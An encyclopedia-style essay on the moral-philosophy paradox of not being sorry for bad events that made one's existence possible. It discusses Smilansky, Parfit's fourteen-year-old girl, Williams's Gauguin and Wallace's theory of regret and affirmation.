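# The Paradox of Not Being Sorry for a Past Wrong

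## What is the paradox?

The paradox of not being sorry is a problem in moral philosophy about the attitude people should take to bad events that led to something they value. It seems that good people are sorry that bad things have happened. Yet many people exist only because a death or war brought their parents together or changed when they were conceived, and they do not wish that it had never happened. Saul Smilansky, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, raised the problem in the article *On Not Being Sorry About The Morally Bad* (2005) and returned to it in a chapter of *10 Moral Paradoxes* (2007). He argued that it is sometimes permissible not to be sorry when bad things happen, and perhaps even to be happy about them.

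One of Smilansky's examples comes from his own family. Gerald Lang, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, describes it in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small* (2009), a review of the book. Smilansky had an older sister who died in infancy. If she had lived, his parents would almost certainly never have conceived him. He is not sorry to be alive, and so he is not sorry that she died, though he may well be sorry for her and for their parents.

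The biology of conception justifies the words "almost certainly". Each person grows from one egg and one sperm. A woman usually releases a single egg in each monthly cycle, and any of many millions of sperm, nearly all genetically different, could fertilise it. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who brought this fact into ethics in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), claimed that anyone whose parents had not conceived them within about a month of the actual time would in fact never have existed. A month is a cautious figure because it guarantees a different egg, but even an hour's delay would probably have let a different sperm reach the same egg. A couple with a small child at home keeps a different schedule from a couple in mourning, so even if Smilansky's parents had wanted a second child anyway, they would have been very unlikely to conceive one at the same moment. They might have had a son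 and given him the same name, but he would have been as distinct from Smilansky as any brother. Philosophers call the sister's death an identity-affecting event because, without it, different people would later have come into existence.

The difficulty is easier to see as a set of numbered claims, reconstructed here in wording that is not Smilansky's. In his example, "this event" is the sister's death and "this person" is Smilansky himself.

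1. A good person is sorry that bad things happened.
2. Being sorry that something happened includes preferring, on balance, that it had not happened.
3. Without this event, this person would not exist.
4. One may rightly be glad, on balance, that this person exists.
5. One cannot coherently prefer, on balance, that the event had not happened and also be glad, on balance, that the person exists.

Claims 1 and 2 together imply that a good person must prefer, on balance, that the sister had lived. Claim 4 implies that the same person may be glad, on balance, that Smilansky exists. But according to claim 3 his existence depended on the sister's death, and claim 5 then rules out holding both attitudes. A good person would therefore be permitted to hold an attitude that excludes one she is obliged to hold, and no consistent morality can include both the permission and the obligation.

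Smilansky denies that claim 1 holds as a general rule. Someone might instead try to avoid claim 3 by wishing for a past in which the sister lived and the brother was born anyway. In later work on historical tragedies, Smilansky grants that such a past is logically possible. But he answers, as Johnson recounts in *Morally, we should prefer to exist* (2015), that a past without the tragedy but with the same people is far more remote from the actual past than one with neither. A person can wish for the remote possibility, much as people wish that nobody ever died, but a preference on balance has to compare what happened with what would realistically have happened instead.

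Claim 5 is the most disputed. It looks undeniable if both attitudes rank the same two pasts, the actual one and the one in which the sister lives and the brother never exists, because nobody can coherently rank each above the other. But a man who is glad to be alive may instead be comparing his life with a past in which his sister still died and his parents had no more children. If so, he takes her death as given and leaves open whether it should have happened. R. Jay Wallace, who has written the fullest account of regret and its opposite, thinks that being attached to one's own life commits one to more than this.

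### The definition of a paradox

R. M. Sainsbury, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, took up Smilansky's problem in the third edition of *Paradoxes* (2009). Sainsbury defines a paradox as an apparently unacceptable conclusion that follows by apparently acceptable reasoning from apparently acceptable premises. The five claims fit this definition because each looks acceptable on its own, but together they lead to the apparently unacceptable conclusion that a decent person who is glad to exist must be either incoherent or not so decent after all. Since these appearances may be wrong, a solution would show that one of the premises is false, that the reasoning contains a mistake, or that people can accept the conclusion.

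The third edition has a new chapter on moral paradoxes, which Sainsbury says in its foreword (2009) he wrote after reading Smilansky's book. The chapter's third section, "Not Being Sorry", runs from page 31 to page 34, before a section on moral dilemmas. Sainsbury put the chapter near the front of the book, which also covers the Liar and the paradox of the heap, because he thought its discussion more straightforward than that of almost any other chapter, though an easy discussion can still matter. In his review of Smilansky's book in the *Times Literary Supplement*, Sainsbury wrote that "finding views we can live with" about such cases would count as some progress in moral life.

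In *Recipes for Moral Paradox* (2012), Andrew Sneddon points out that a thing can be bad in one respect and good overall without paradox. A paradox needs the two verdicts to conflict when everything has been taken into account. So it is no paradox that the death of a baby was terrible and that a philosopher's life came of it. This is why claims 2 and 4 include the phrase "on balance". Without it, the conflict would disappear, because a person can easily have some reason to wish an event away and some reason to welcome what followed. Sneddon also borrows from Sainsbury a ten-point scale of paradoxicality, on which a merely apparent paradox scores one and a deeply challenging one scores ten.

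Smilansky would put some of his paradoxes near the top of that scale. He calls them existential, meaning that the reasoning is sound and the moral reality it describes is absurd. Lang finds this overexcited. In his view, a moral paradox is a moral problem that either resists solution or leaves some dissatisfaction when solved, and the sensible response is to keep working on it. The list above gives Lang some support, since there is serious reason to doubt at least two of its claims before concluding that morality is absurd.

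The paradox can be confused with Smilansky's puzzle of fortunate misfortune. In *Fortunate Misfortune Revisited* (2023), he describes someone whose early hardship made possible a later success that outweighs it. The puzzle is whether the hardship was a misfortune at all. Smilansky notes that this puzzle does not arise in the same way when some people suffer and their descendants benefit. The sister's death was plainly a misfortune for her, whatever her brother went on to do. The paradox here concerns the attitude he should take to her death.

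### Sorry for and sorry that

Smilansky can say that he is not sorry about the death without sounding heartless, because the word "sorry" covers two attitudes. Being sorry for people means feeling sympathy with those who suffered from an event. Being sorry that something happened is an attitude to the event itself, and people usually suppose that it includes a wish that the event had not happened. A brother can feel for the baby who had no life and for the parents who buried her without wishing for a past in which she grew up and he never existed. Smilansky concludes only that the brother in such a case need not be sorry that the death occurred.

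The distinction softens the conclusion, but the conflict remains because claims 1 and 2 are about the event. One argument against claim 2 is that a person can be sorry for an act of her own without regretting it. This argument rests partly on counterexamples and partly on alleged flaws in the reasoning from being sorry to regret. It is most appealing in the case of apology. To regret an act is to wish one had not done it. But a person's acts have, loosely speaking, made her who she is, so to regret many of them is to wish to be a different person, which seems a strange thing to demand of someone who only wants to apologise.

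Everyday examples are harder to interpret than they look. In the 2006 World Cup final, the French midfielder Zinedine Zidane headbutted an Italian defender. He later apologised on television but said he did not regret it. A reader asked the philosopher Alastair Norcross (2006) whether this was coherent. Norcross replied that it depended on what Zidane was apologising for, and that he was surely sorry to have caused France embarrassment and shame. On that reading, Zidane was sorry about an effect of the headbutt but not for the headbutt itself, so he is not an example of someone who is sorry for an act he does not regret.

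Giving up claim 2 would mostly restate the difficulty rather than resolve it. Suppose that being sorry that the sister died only means being sad about a real loss. Then Smilansky can be sorry that she died and still be glad to exist. But one can still ask whether a good person would prefer, on balance, the past in which she lived. If so, that preference conflicts with being glad to exist, just as being sorry seemed to. If not, Smilansky was right about the preference, and his only mistake was to describe lacking it as not being sorry.

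Janna Thompson had already described a similar problem, which she called the apology paradox. A sincere apology seems to include a wish that the act had not occurred, yet people cannot sincerely wish this of acts on which their own existence depends. *The apology paradox and the non-identity problem* (2002) treats this as a backward-looking version of Parfit's non-identity problem, the problem of explaining what is wrong with a choice that gives someone a poor start in life when that person would otherwise never have existed. It proposes that each judgement belongs to its own time, and that the problem seems paradoxical because we look at it from two times at once. This partly explains why both judgements about the sister seem right. While she was ill or in danger, everyone had reason to want her to live and there was no brother to consider. But when the brother, now grown, asks himself whether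 he is sorry that she died, he is asking at one time and needs an answer that holds at that time.

### What people are glad of

Discussions of these cases often group together events that are morally very different. The sister's death was a misfortune. As far as the example goes, nobody did wrong, so there is no wronged person whose complaint the brother might slight by being glad.

Suppose instead that a man exists because an invading army drove his grandparents from their homes into the same refugee camp. Here other people did the wrong, and those they expelled have a complaint against them. If the grandson does not wish the expulsion undone, he can seem to side with the army, or at least to benefit from its crime with too little unease. Now suppose that a woman lies to her partner about contraception and later loves the child. She is glad of the result of her own wrong. She could have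 chosen not to lie, and unlike the grandson, she owes an apology, in her case to her partner. Parfit's fourteen-year-old girl, who decides to have a child, is a similar case if her decision was wrong.

Smilansky's own examples, as Lang reports them, are misfortunes. They involve wrongdoing only as a comparison, since it would have been wrong to cause the deaths on purpose. Even if it is permissible not to be sorry about a misfortune, it takes further argument to show that the same is true of a wrong, especially one's own.

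In his other kind of example, a traffic accident kills several prominent and virulent racists. Smilansky thinks that members of the racial groups they targeted need not be sorry that the accident happened. This permission is wider than the earlier one, since they need not be sorry for the dead either. It relies on the thought that sorrow would be too much to ask of people whom the dead had tried to harm. Nobody owes their life to the accident, so claims 3 to 5 don't apply, and the example bears only on claim 1.

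Smilansky then moves from not being sorry to being happy. In one formulation, his paradox is that morality apparently approves of "being happy over something bad that it would not allow one to do". This is a long step, because someone who is not sorry about a death may have no feeling about it, while someone who is happy about it has a favourable attitude to it. The "perhaps" in his 2005 article suggests that he knew the step was long.

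### Lang's objections

Lang doubts that the sister's case should trouble anyone much. People have no power over what happened before their own conception, so their lack of sorrow about it can never accompany a failure to act. He sees no cause for deep concern if morality tolerates this. The objection has some force, because part of what is disturbing about a person unmoved by bad events is the suspicion that he would have let them happen. But powerlessness cannot be the whole explanation, because a good person is sorry about last night's earthquake in a distant country even though nobody could have prevented it. The objection also does not apply to the parents, who were alive when their daughter died and later had a son they had every reason to be glad of. If they loved him as parents do, they faced the same conflict.

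Lang also suggests, tentatively, that existence of this kind has little to do with morality. Parents have no duty to bring any particular child into the world, since another happy child might have existed instead. Being glad that one exists therefore earns no moral credit, and perhaps not being sorry about what one's existence required is not morally suspect either. But the two attitudes are not parallel, because nobody had a moral reason to want Smilansky in particular to exist, while everyone had a strong moral reason to want the baby to survive. Considered impartially, then, there is much more reason to prefer the past in which she lived, and a brother who does not wish for that past is giving special weight to his own life. He may well be entitled to do so, but showing this requires a defence of partiality, which his parents' lack of a duty to conceive him does not provide.

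Lang appeals to partiality in the case of the racists. Sorrow depends on where a person stands, and so many lives end or fall apart every day that no one can register more than a trace of them. If the sorrow a stranger's death calls for is always extremely faint, it hardly matters whether someone feels very little or none. This describes accurately how people feel, but it overlooks why the people in Smilansky's example are not sorry. Most people feel nothing about most deaths because they have not heard of them or are thinking of something else. The people in the example have heard about the crash and decline to be sorry because of who died in it. Their attitude includes a judgement about the dead, which is either justified or not, however little feeling goes with it. Lang does not claim that the point helps with the sister's case, and it would not, because the death of a child in one's own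 family is not a distant event.

Lang is more convincing about happiness. Even virulent racists do not deserve to die if they have killed nobody, and it is hard to reconcile that with being glad that they are dead. He suggests that Smilansky could have stopped at the absence of sorrow, and in this case Smilansky would have lost little by doing so. The racists' targets have reason to welcome being safer, rather than the deaths themselves, and they would have had the same reason if the racists had emigrated or changed their minds.

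The sister's case is harder to answer. If claim 5 is true, a man who is glad on balance to exist must prefer the actual past to the one in which she lived, if he ranks the two at all. That preference goes beyond not being sorry, but it falls well short of being happy about her death, because a preference between two whole pasts is not a feeling about each thing they contain. Similarly, a patient who would choose an amputation again does not have to be happy about losing the leg.

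## Does being glad of a wrong act later make it right?

Nobody was to blame for the death of Smilansky's sister, so his gladness could not excuse anyone. But when people are glad of what came of their own wrong, their gladness can look like a defence of the act. The standard example is a girl of fourteen who chooses to have a child. Parfit describes her in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), a set of sections from *Reasons and Persons*. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start in life, which affects him throughout his life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, with a better start.

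Parfit shows that having a child when she did was not worse for her son, though a friend might have warned her before she conceived that it would be. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. Her son's only alternative was never to exist, and a life worth living is not worse for a person than that. If causing someone to exist can benefit him, which philosophers dispute, her choice benefited her son; otherwise, it was neither better nor worse for him. Yet Parfit, like most people who consider the case, believes it would have been better if she had waited, and the non-identity problem is to explain why.

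If she doesn't wait, no particular person is worse off, because waiting would lead to a different child. The friend's advice can still be defended if "her child" means whichever child she has, since that child will probably do better if she waits. Read this way, the advice sounds like the familiar principle against making a particular person worse off, but that principle doesn't apply. Parfit compares this reading to praising a general for always making his the winning side when he does so by changing sides whenever he is about to lose.

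An appeal to rights also fails to explain why an act can still be wrong when someone is later glad of it. Parfit recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been fourteen when she had him, and his early years had been hard for both of them, but he was glad to be alive. He thought it outrageous to suggest that it would have been better if he had never been born. If the objection to his mother's choice were that it gave him a right to a good start that nobody could fulfil, he could remove the objection by waiving the right. Parfit still agrees with the politician, which suggests that the objection does not rest on this right.

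Parfit's answer for cases like this is the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. According to Q, if the same number of people would ever live in either of two possible outcomes, the worse outcome is the one in which people are worse off or have a lower quality of life. Q applies even when the two outcomes contain different people, so it implies that it would have been better if the girl had waited. It does not apply when the number of people differs. Parfit thought that ethics needs a wider principle for those cases, which he called Theory X and which would also explain why Q is true.

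Parfit argues that the objection is just as strong when nobody is worse off. He compares two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. The first would test pregnant women for a treatable condition that causes a disability in the child they are carrying. The second would test women before they conceive for an untreatable condition that has the same effect but always disappears within two months, and would warn those who have it to wait. Either programme would reduce the number of children with the disability by 1,000 a year. Cancelling the first would be worse for the children whom treatment would have cured, while cancelling the second would be worse for nobody, because the affected children would otherwise not exist. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile and calls this the No-Difference View. If he is right, the girl cannot weaken the objection to her choice by pointing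 out that her son lost nothing by it.

Q has an uncomfortable implication for the son, which Parfit reaches in three steps:

1. In 1990, the better outcome is the one in which the girl waits.
2. In 2020, it is still true that waiting would have been better.
3. So it would have been better if some other child had existed instead of her actual son.

The second step follows from the first because nobody can consistently make a claim and later deny it. This conflicts with the proposal about the apology paradox that each judgement belongs to its own time. Anyone who cannot accept the conclusion about the son must withdraw the original advice to wait.

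Parfit accepts the conclusion, and believes he could accept it even if he were the son. It implies that a child born later would probably have had a better life, not that the son's existence is bad. It also need not imply that the son or his mother rationally ought to regret that she had him. Perhaps she should feel some moral regret, since waiting would have been better, and she probably made the outcome worse for herself too. But Parfit does not think this makes it irrational for her not to regret the act on balance. He says her love for her son is enough to defeat that charge.

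Of the five claims that make up the paradox, Parfit in effect gives up claim 2, that being sorry that something happened includes preferring, on balance, that it had not. She can be sorry that she acted as she did, by feeling moral regret, without preferring a past that does not contain her son. Giving up claim 2 leaves open whether she should have that preference anyway. Parfit says she is not irrational if she lacks it. But the paradox is about what a good person would prefer, and a good person might have to meet a higher standard than rationality. On the moral question, Parfit says only "perhaps".

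### Justification by success

Parfit does not suggest that the mother's love justifies her decision. The philosopher Bernard Williams came closer to such a view in the 1981 version of his essay *Moral Luck*. He imagines a painter called Gauguin, not meant to match the historical one, who abandons his family for a life in which he can paint. This Gauguin cares about what his family will suffer but goes anyway, though he cannot know whether he has the gifts to succeed. Williams claims that only success can justify the choice. Gauguin has a basis for thinking he was justified if he succeeds, but none if he fails as a painter.

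No moral rule could have given him this justification in advance. He could not apply a rule that excuses great artists, because he does not yet know whether he is one, and a rule that excuses people who are convinced of their own greatness would also excuse the deluded. How he fails also matters. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting again, his choice was for nothing and he is not justified. But the injury does not show that he was wrong to think he could be a painter.

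Williams's explanation depends on regret. If Gauguin succeeds, painting becomes a large part of what makes his life significant to him. Because he looks back from within that life, his most basic regrets cannot be about the decision that made it possible. If he fails, they must be about that decision. In this sense, Williams writes, the decision can be "justified, for him, by success". The words "for him" matter because success gives Gauguin no right to have his family accept the justification, and they still have a complaint against him. Thomas Nagel, who responded to the original version of the essay, thought the example shows only that Gauguin's most basic feelings about his past need not be moral ones.

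Wallace thinks that success does not give Gauguin even a limited justification for leaving. In *Replies*, where he answers three critics of his book *The View from Here* (2013), Wallace divides Williams's argument into two steps. The first is that a successful Gauguin cannot feel what Wallace calls all-in regret about leaving, which includes a preference, on balance, that he had stayed. Gauguin is now attached to his career, which he could not have had without leaving, and Wallace thinks that attachment to something extends to whatever was necessary for it. He calls this tendency the affirmation dynamic. The second step is that, because Gauguin cannot regret the decision in this way, it was justified after all.

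Wallace rejects the second step, using the fourteen-year-old girl as a counterexample. Her love for her child prevents all-in regret, just as Gauguin's attachment to painting does, but she still ought not to have made the decision she did. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), Wallace says more generally that a decision that was wrong at the time can create attachments that later prevent the agent from regretting it.

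Two other philosophers think Wallace has misread Williams. Carla Bagnoli takes Williams to begin with reasons rather than psychology. On her reading, people's most fundamental reasons come from their deepest projects. She takes Gauguin's reasons to paint to justify his leaving, and this justification to explain why he need not feel all-in regret. Véronique Munoz-Dardé also doubts that Williams argues from psychology to justification. She suggests that someone who has lived a life is in a better position to see whether it contains enough significance.

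Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, answers that neither reading explains why Gauguin has to wait for success. If his reasons to paint justified leaving from the start, it is unclear what success could add. Some consequentialists could say that the value of his paintings outweighs his family's suffering, but Williams did not think of justification that way. Wallace also cannot see how the significance that the older Gauguin finds in his life could even seem to justify the decision, except by limiting what Gauguin can regret.

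Williams's text supports Wallace here, since it explains justification by success in terms of what Gauguin's most basic regrets can be about. But it also weakens Wallace's objection. If "justified, for him" means only that those regrets cannot be about the decision, Williams infers nothing further from Gauguin's inability to regret it. Wallace and Williams would then disagree largely about whether this should be called justification.

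Wallace has a further reason not to call Gauguin's decision justified. According to Josep Corbí's *Justification, Attachments and Regret*, Wallace argues that Gauguin's wife and children have a claim against him, which they may press or withdraw, because his decision was unjustified. Corbí replies that in a moral dilemma a person may have to wrong someone whatever he does, and his choice may still be justified. Since Wallace leaves open whether moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, he cannot infer from the wrong to the family that the decision was unjustified overall. This casts doubt on Wallace's verdict about Gauguin, but it does not show that a decision must be justified if the person who made it cannot regret it. The girl's case is a counterexample to that inference, provided her decision was a mistake.

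The reviewer of *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that Wallace can combine his verdict on the act with his view of regret. A final verdict that Gauguin acted wrongly would normally call for all-in regret. Gauguin would then have reason to adopt two attitudes that exclude each other.

### Why future gladness is a poor guide

Elizabeth Harman had already offered a way out of this difficulty in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). She denies that people must prefer whichever past they know would have been better. The young mother may recognise that things would have gone much better overall if she had waited, and that she would have loved the other child too, but she can still reasonably prefer the past that contains the child she has. If so, she can judge that her act was wrong without having to prefer, on balance, that she had not done it.

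Harman's main target is the reasoning that you should do something because you will be glad you did it. One evening she was choosing between working on her paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. The fourteen-year-old might likewise reason that she should conceive now because she will be glad she did. Harman's reasoning about the paper looks good and the girl's looks bad, although they have the same form.

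A principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires would support both. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will not then be worse placed to know the facts or to judge what is valuable. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. If someone expects that she will later hold a belief reasonably, on evidence at least as good as she has now, she should treat her future self as an expert and hold the belief now.

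Harman argues that desires differ from beliefs. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change, but what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her child. The girl does not yet have a child to love, and she can see that her life will go much better if she waits. She can therefore predict that she will reasonably be glad she conceived, even though it would be unreasonable for her to prefer it now.

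The girl would be glad whichever way she chose. Suppose she waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties. She will love him and be glad that she did not conceive at fourteen, because then she would never have had him. The same reasoning would therefore lead her to conclude both that she should conceive now and that she should not. This contradiction shows that the reasoning is flawed, but Harman thinks it does not fully explain the flaw. The girl could avoid the contradiction by concluding only that either choice is reasonable, but it would still be unreasonable for her to conceive now.

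Asking which choice would make her more glad would not help the girl either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. Yet she would be more intensely glad if she had the child than if she decided against it, because people feel less strongly about a prudent decision than about a child they love.

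Even so, Harman thinks that future gladness is often good evidence about what to do. Working on the paper was the better choice, which is why she should do it and why she would be glad she had. But when a person knows that her gladness would come from love for someone whom the choice will bring into her life, it is no longer good evidence. Likewise, the mother's gladness when looking back reflects her love for her child, so it gives her no reason to think that she chose well at fourteen.

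Harman also defends a stronger claim than Parfit's, that it can be reasonable to prefer the actual past even if it is not better in any way the person should care about. The mother's preferred past is better in one such way, since her child exists in it. But parents who did not give their deaf baby a cochlear implant may love the adult their child has become and be glad they left things as they were. Harman thinks this can be reasonable even if the implant would have made things better for everyone, including the child, though she acknowledges that the comparison between deaf and hearing lives is controversial.

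### Remorse and blame

Remorse and blame are usually appropriate responses to a wrong act. In *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, Bernhard Salow agrees with Harman and Wallace that later gladness cannot make a wrong act right, but argues that it can make remorse and blame inappropriate.

In his example, a childless couple are choosing which of two boys of similar age and background to adopt. If they do not adopt Alfred, competent but emotionally distant foster parents will raise him, and he will have a reasonably satisfying life. If they do not adopt Bob, he will almost inevitably grow up in misery, unable to form meaningful relationships or find fulfilling work. The couple know all this and adopt Alfred because he has an extremely cute smile. This is wrong, and they have no excuse. But they come to love Alfred as their son and are extremely glad they chose him.

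Salow distinguishes judging a past act with later information from judging it with later values. He illustrates this with two new versions of Gauguin. One stakes his family's life savings on a single number at roulette and wins. He is glad he did it, but only because he now knows where the ball landed. Given what he knew when he placed the bet, he must still condemn it, and remorse is appropriate. The other Gauguin leaves his family, discovers a great talent for painting, and then becomes too ill to paint. Knowing how things turned out, he wishes he had stayed. But if he ignores the illness, which he could not have foreseen, and judges by how much he now values art, he can approve of having left.

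In Salow's view, later approval protects a person from remorse only if it rests on her later values and the information she had when she acted. Those values must also have a genuine claim on her, because any act will look right by sufficiently perverse standards. Alfred's parents meet both conditions, since they rightly give his welfare special weight now and knew from the beginning that adopting him would be best for him.

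To show why such approval matters, Salow considers a case of blame between different people. Omar is in a boat and can reach only one of two islands before the children there die. One island has three children and the other has one. Omar has no special tie to any of them, so he ought to save the three. But he can picture the single child's face, and he saves her instead. Her parent can agree that Omar did wrong and that other people may blame him. But the parent can hardly blame him too, because the parent would have every reason to do the same in his place. Salow concludes that people cannot appropriately blame an agent for an act that their own partial values support, given what the agent knew. He then treats a person's later self like another person, so Alfred's parents cannot appropriately blame themselves. And since blame calls for remorse, he argues, other people should not blame them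 either.

Wallace holds that remorse and blame remain in place in such cases and that only all-in regret becomes unavailable. As Salow points out, Wallace supports this with examples like the roulette win, in which approval depends on later information. Those examples do not count against Salow's view. But Salow's own argument has a weakness. Omar acted out of concern for the child, as her parent would have. Alfred's parents chose him for his smile, but their later approval is based on his welfare. Salow concedes that Omar's case may depend on the match between motive and approval, and says that a principle limited to cases with this match would serve his purposes equally well. But such a principle would not seem to cover the adoption, where motive and approval do not match.

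Whether Alfred's parents can feel remorse also depends on what remorse includes. Salow thinks they could feel it only by rejecting the value they now place in Alfred. This is plausible if remorse includes a wish, on balance, that they had chosen otherwise. But remorse can be just painful self-reproach for having done wrong. The parents can be ashamed of having decided two children's futures on the basis of a smile without wishing that Alfred had gone elsewhere. Wallace's position requires only this kind of remorse, which fits Salow's own judgement that the parents acted wrongly and without excuse.

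It is also unclear whether Salow's protection extends to the fourteen-year-old girl. Alfred's parents had a particular boy in mind when they chose, but the girl had no particular child in mind when she conceived. It is therefore hard to say which choice would have fit her present love for her son, given what she knew then. Salow uses adoption as an example partly to avoid this difficulty.

Unlike the girl's son, Bob is worse off than he would have been if the couple had chosen differently. Salow considers allowing victims to blame wrongdoers when other people may not, much as Williams allowed Gauguin's family to keep their complaint. But he asks what Bob would be doing in blaming the couple, if not calling for remorse, and why nobody else may take up his case. Salow is inclined to say that Bob may be upset and perhaps even demand compensation, but that blaming the couple would be an understandable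 mistake. That is a lot to expect of Bob. The couple's love for Alfred has changed nothing between them and Bob, and if he may demand compensation from people who wronged him without excuse, it is hard to see why he may not also blame them.

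## Does being glad of the result commit one to being glad of the wrong?

Wallace's verdict on the fourteen-year-old girl rests on a theory of two opposed attitudes to the past, which he sets out in *The View from Here*. Someone who feels all-in regret about an event would have changed it if she had had the power. Someone who affirms it prefers, on balance, that it happened as it did, though she need not feel any joy about it. On Wallace's definitions, nobody can hold both attitudes towards the same thing at the same time, because she would have to be both willing and unwilling to change it if she could.

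Wallace compares both attitudes to intentions, which must meet stricter standards than wishes. A man can wish to be fit and wish never to exercise. But if he intends to catch the six o'clock train and knows he will miss it unless he leaves work early, he must either intend to leave early or give up on catching the train. In Wallace's view, affirmation works like intending an end. If a mother affirms her child's existence and knows the child would not have existed had she not conceived when she did, she must also affirm her decision to conceive. If she refused, it would be doubtful whether she affirmed the child without qualification. This is the affirmation dynamic, and it extends beyond her own decisions. If the child's ancestors met only because a war drove them into the same refugee camp, she must affirm the war too.

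Regret does not spread in the same way. Someone who regrets the fire that destroyed a fine building need not regret that anyone built it, although the building had to exist to burn. To will that the building had survived, she need only will what would have saved it. Wallace therefore thinks she must regret whatever was enough, in the circumstances, to cause the fire, such as arson.

### Conditional and unconditional affirmation

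People who admire firefighters for rescuing a family are glad of the rescue given the fire, but they are not glad that the house caught fire. Wallace calls this conditional affirmation. Unconditional affirmation is being glad that something is part of the history of the world at all, taking into account everything it involved. Only unconditional affirmation commits a person to affirming what was necessary for the thing she is glad of. Wallace thinks that love for a person normally includes unconditional affirmation.

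A ranking of possible pasts makes the difference clearer. The ranking is an illustration and does not come from Wallace. Take the woman who lied to her partner about contraception and now loves the child they had, and suppose that they would have avoided a pregnancy if she had told the truth. She can compare four pasts:

- the lie and the child, which is what happened
- the lie without the child, because she happened not to conceive
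- neither the lie nor the child
- the child without the lie, because her partner agreed to a pregnancy and they somehow conceived the same child

If she prefers what happened, with both the lie and the child, to a past with the lie but no child, she is glad of the child, given the lie. She can also prefer a past with neither to what happened, and then she regrets the lie on balance. These preferences are consistent, just as an athlete can prefer silver to bronze and gold to silver. Her gladness conflicts with her regret only if she also prefers what happened to a past with neither.

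| Order | Glad of the child, regrets the lie on balance | Glad of the child, affirms the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Child without the lie | Child without the lie |
| Second | Neither | Lie and child (actual) |
| Third | Lie and child (actual) | Neither |
| Worst | Lie without the child | Lie without the child |

The paradox's fifth claim is that being glad of the child and regretting the lie exclude each other. This is true if being glad means preferring what happened to a past with neither the lie nor the child. If it means only preferring what happened to a past with the lie but not the child, the claim is false and the paradox disappears. The paradox therefore depends largely on whether someone who loves a person can be glad of that person only conditionally, given that the lie was told.

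### Can gladness about a loved person be conditional?

In a symposium on Wallace's book, Niko Kolodny doubts that any affirmation is really conditional. In the fire case, he suggests, we affirm the lives of the people in danger. For them to survive, either there had to be no fire or the firefighters had to save them. We affirm this either-or condition without qualification, and since it could have held without a fire, we need not affirm the fire. Wallace replies that this fits the firefighters but may not fit other cases. He can be glad that he took an umbrella to work, given that it rained, without any view about whether it should have rained. Similarly, a person can intend to appear at the courthouse if summoned for jury duty while hoping for a summons, dreading one or not caring.

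Kolodny's analysis shows that a child is a harder case than a fire because the child would not have existed without the lie, whereas the family would have been alive without the fire. But Wallace's reply also raises a problem for his own theory. If he can be glad of his umbrella without taking a stand on the rain, perhaps a mother can be glad of her child without taking a stand on the lie. Wallace concedes that he has no argument that affirmation which is conditional "all the way down" would be incoherent or unstable. It might even be a desirable kind of serene detachment. He claims only that love is not conditional in this way, and his main evidence is that nearly everyone who has written about the fourteen-year-old girl assumes that she cannot regret having conceived.

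This is fairly weak evidence. Those writers were thinking about a mother, her own decision and the child who resulted from it. Their agreement suggests that she would rank what happened above a past with neither the decision nor the child. It does not show that she would do so because being glad of something makes one glad of whatever was necessary for it, so we can infer little from it about how she would rank a past that contained a massacre.

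Munoz-Dardé and Bagnoli think Wallace leaves too little room for mixed feelings. Munoz-Dardé describes the mosque-cathedral of Córdoba, which a visitor can celebrate while feeling repelled by the history that produced it. Bagnoli imagines a Gauguin who is happy to have followed his vocation and profoundly sorry that he left his family. Wallace agrees that both responses are reasonable. Gauguin can affirm his decision and still be pained by it, and he can also wish he could have had the same career without leaving. Like the woman's preference for having the child without the lie, this wish is compatible with either ranking of the other pasts. In response to the Córdoba example, Wallace distinguishes appreciating something from being attached to it. To love a person is to be invested in them, and he thinks this is in tension with deep ambivalence about whether they should have existed.

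Karen Jones, in *Regret and Affirmation*, asks whether the affirmation dynamic is a psychological habit or something love gives people reason to go along with. If it is only a habit, they can try to stop, or treat the result as an illusion. She accepts that loving someone gives her reason to take joy in that person's existence, but denies that it gives her reason to view the history behind that existence in the same partial way. By Wallace's reasoning, her love would commit her to affirming the Irish Potato Famine, and she thinks nobody she loves could complain if she judged the famine impartially instead.

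In reply, Wallace asks whether we want lovers who take no stand on whether we should have come into their lives, or who would prefer that the conditions for our existence had been absent. Most people would not, but the question is persuasive largely because it brings to mind a lukewarm lover. A man who wishes the famine had never happened need not be lukewarm about his wife, and she might think less of him if he didn't wish it. Jones is more convincing about large historical wrongs. Wallace's question is more troubling when a parent did the wrong, because a child could well be hurt to learn that his mother would undo her lie even though he would then never have existed.

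### Wishing for a different past

Bernard Reginster, another of the symposium's commentators, suggests a way to keep both attitudes. Suppose that the distant ancestors of someone we love met while fleeing a famine. They might have met some other way, and perhaps love commits us only to wishing that they had. James Lenman makes a similar argument in *La Révolution est un bloc?* (2016). In his example, a man rushes out of his house to confront someone who has been selling drugs to his teenage son, and the house explodes just after he leaves. He is glad to be alive and sorry that his son was sold drugs. Lenman sees no difficulty in this, because the man can wish that something else had got him out of the house. The fourteen-year-old's child might likewise have come from the same fertilised egg, frozen and implanted years later.

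Wallace accepts that these wishes make sense but thinks they leave the original question unanswered. Under what he calls the realism condition, a person asking whether she prefers that she had acted otherwise must consider what would in fact have happened. If the girl had not conceived, nobody would have frozen an egg for her, and her child would never have existed. She can wish for the past with the frozen egg, but she still has to decide whether she prefers the actual past or the likely alternative. Reginster and Lenman describe the past that everyone can rank first, but the conflict is about which past ranks second.

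The realism condition does not settle that conflict in Wallace's favour, however. Suppose the woman who lied asks what would have happened without the lie. The realistic answer is that she would not have had the child. But if she asks what would have happened without the child, the realistic answer may be that she would still have lied but not conceived. She can regret the lie when she compares what happened with the first alternative, and be glad of the child when she compares it with the second, without contradicting herself. To show that being glad of the child commits her to being glad of the lie, Wallace needs the further principle that affirming something commits a person to affirming what was necessary for it, which he bases on the likeness between affirmation and intention.

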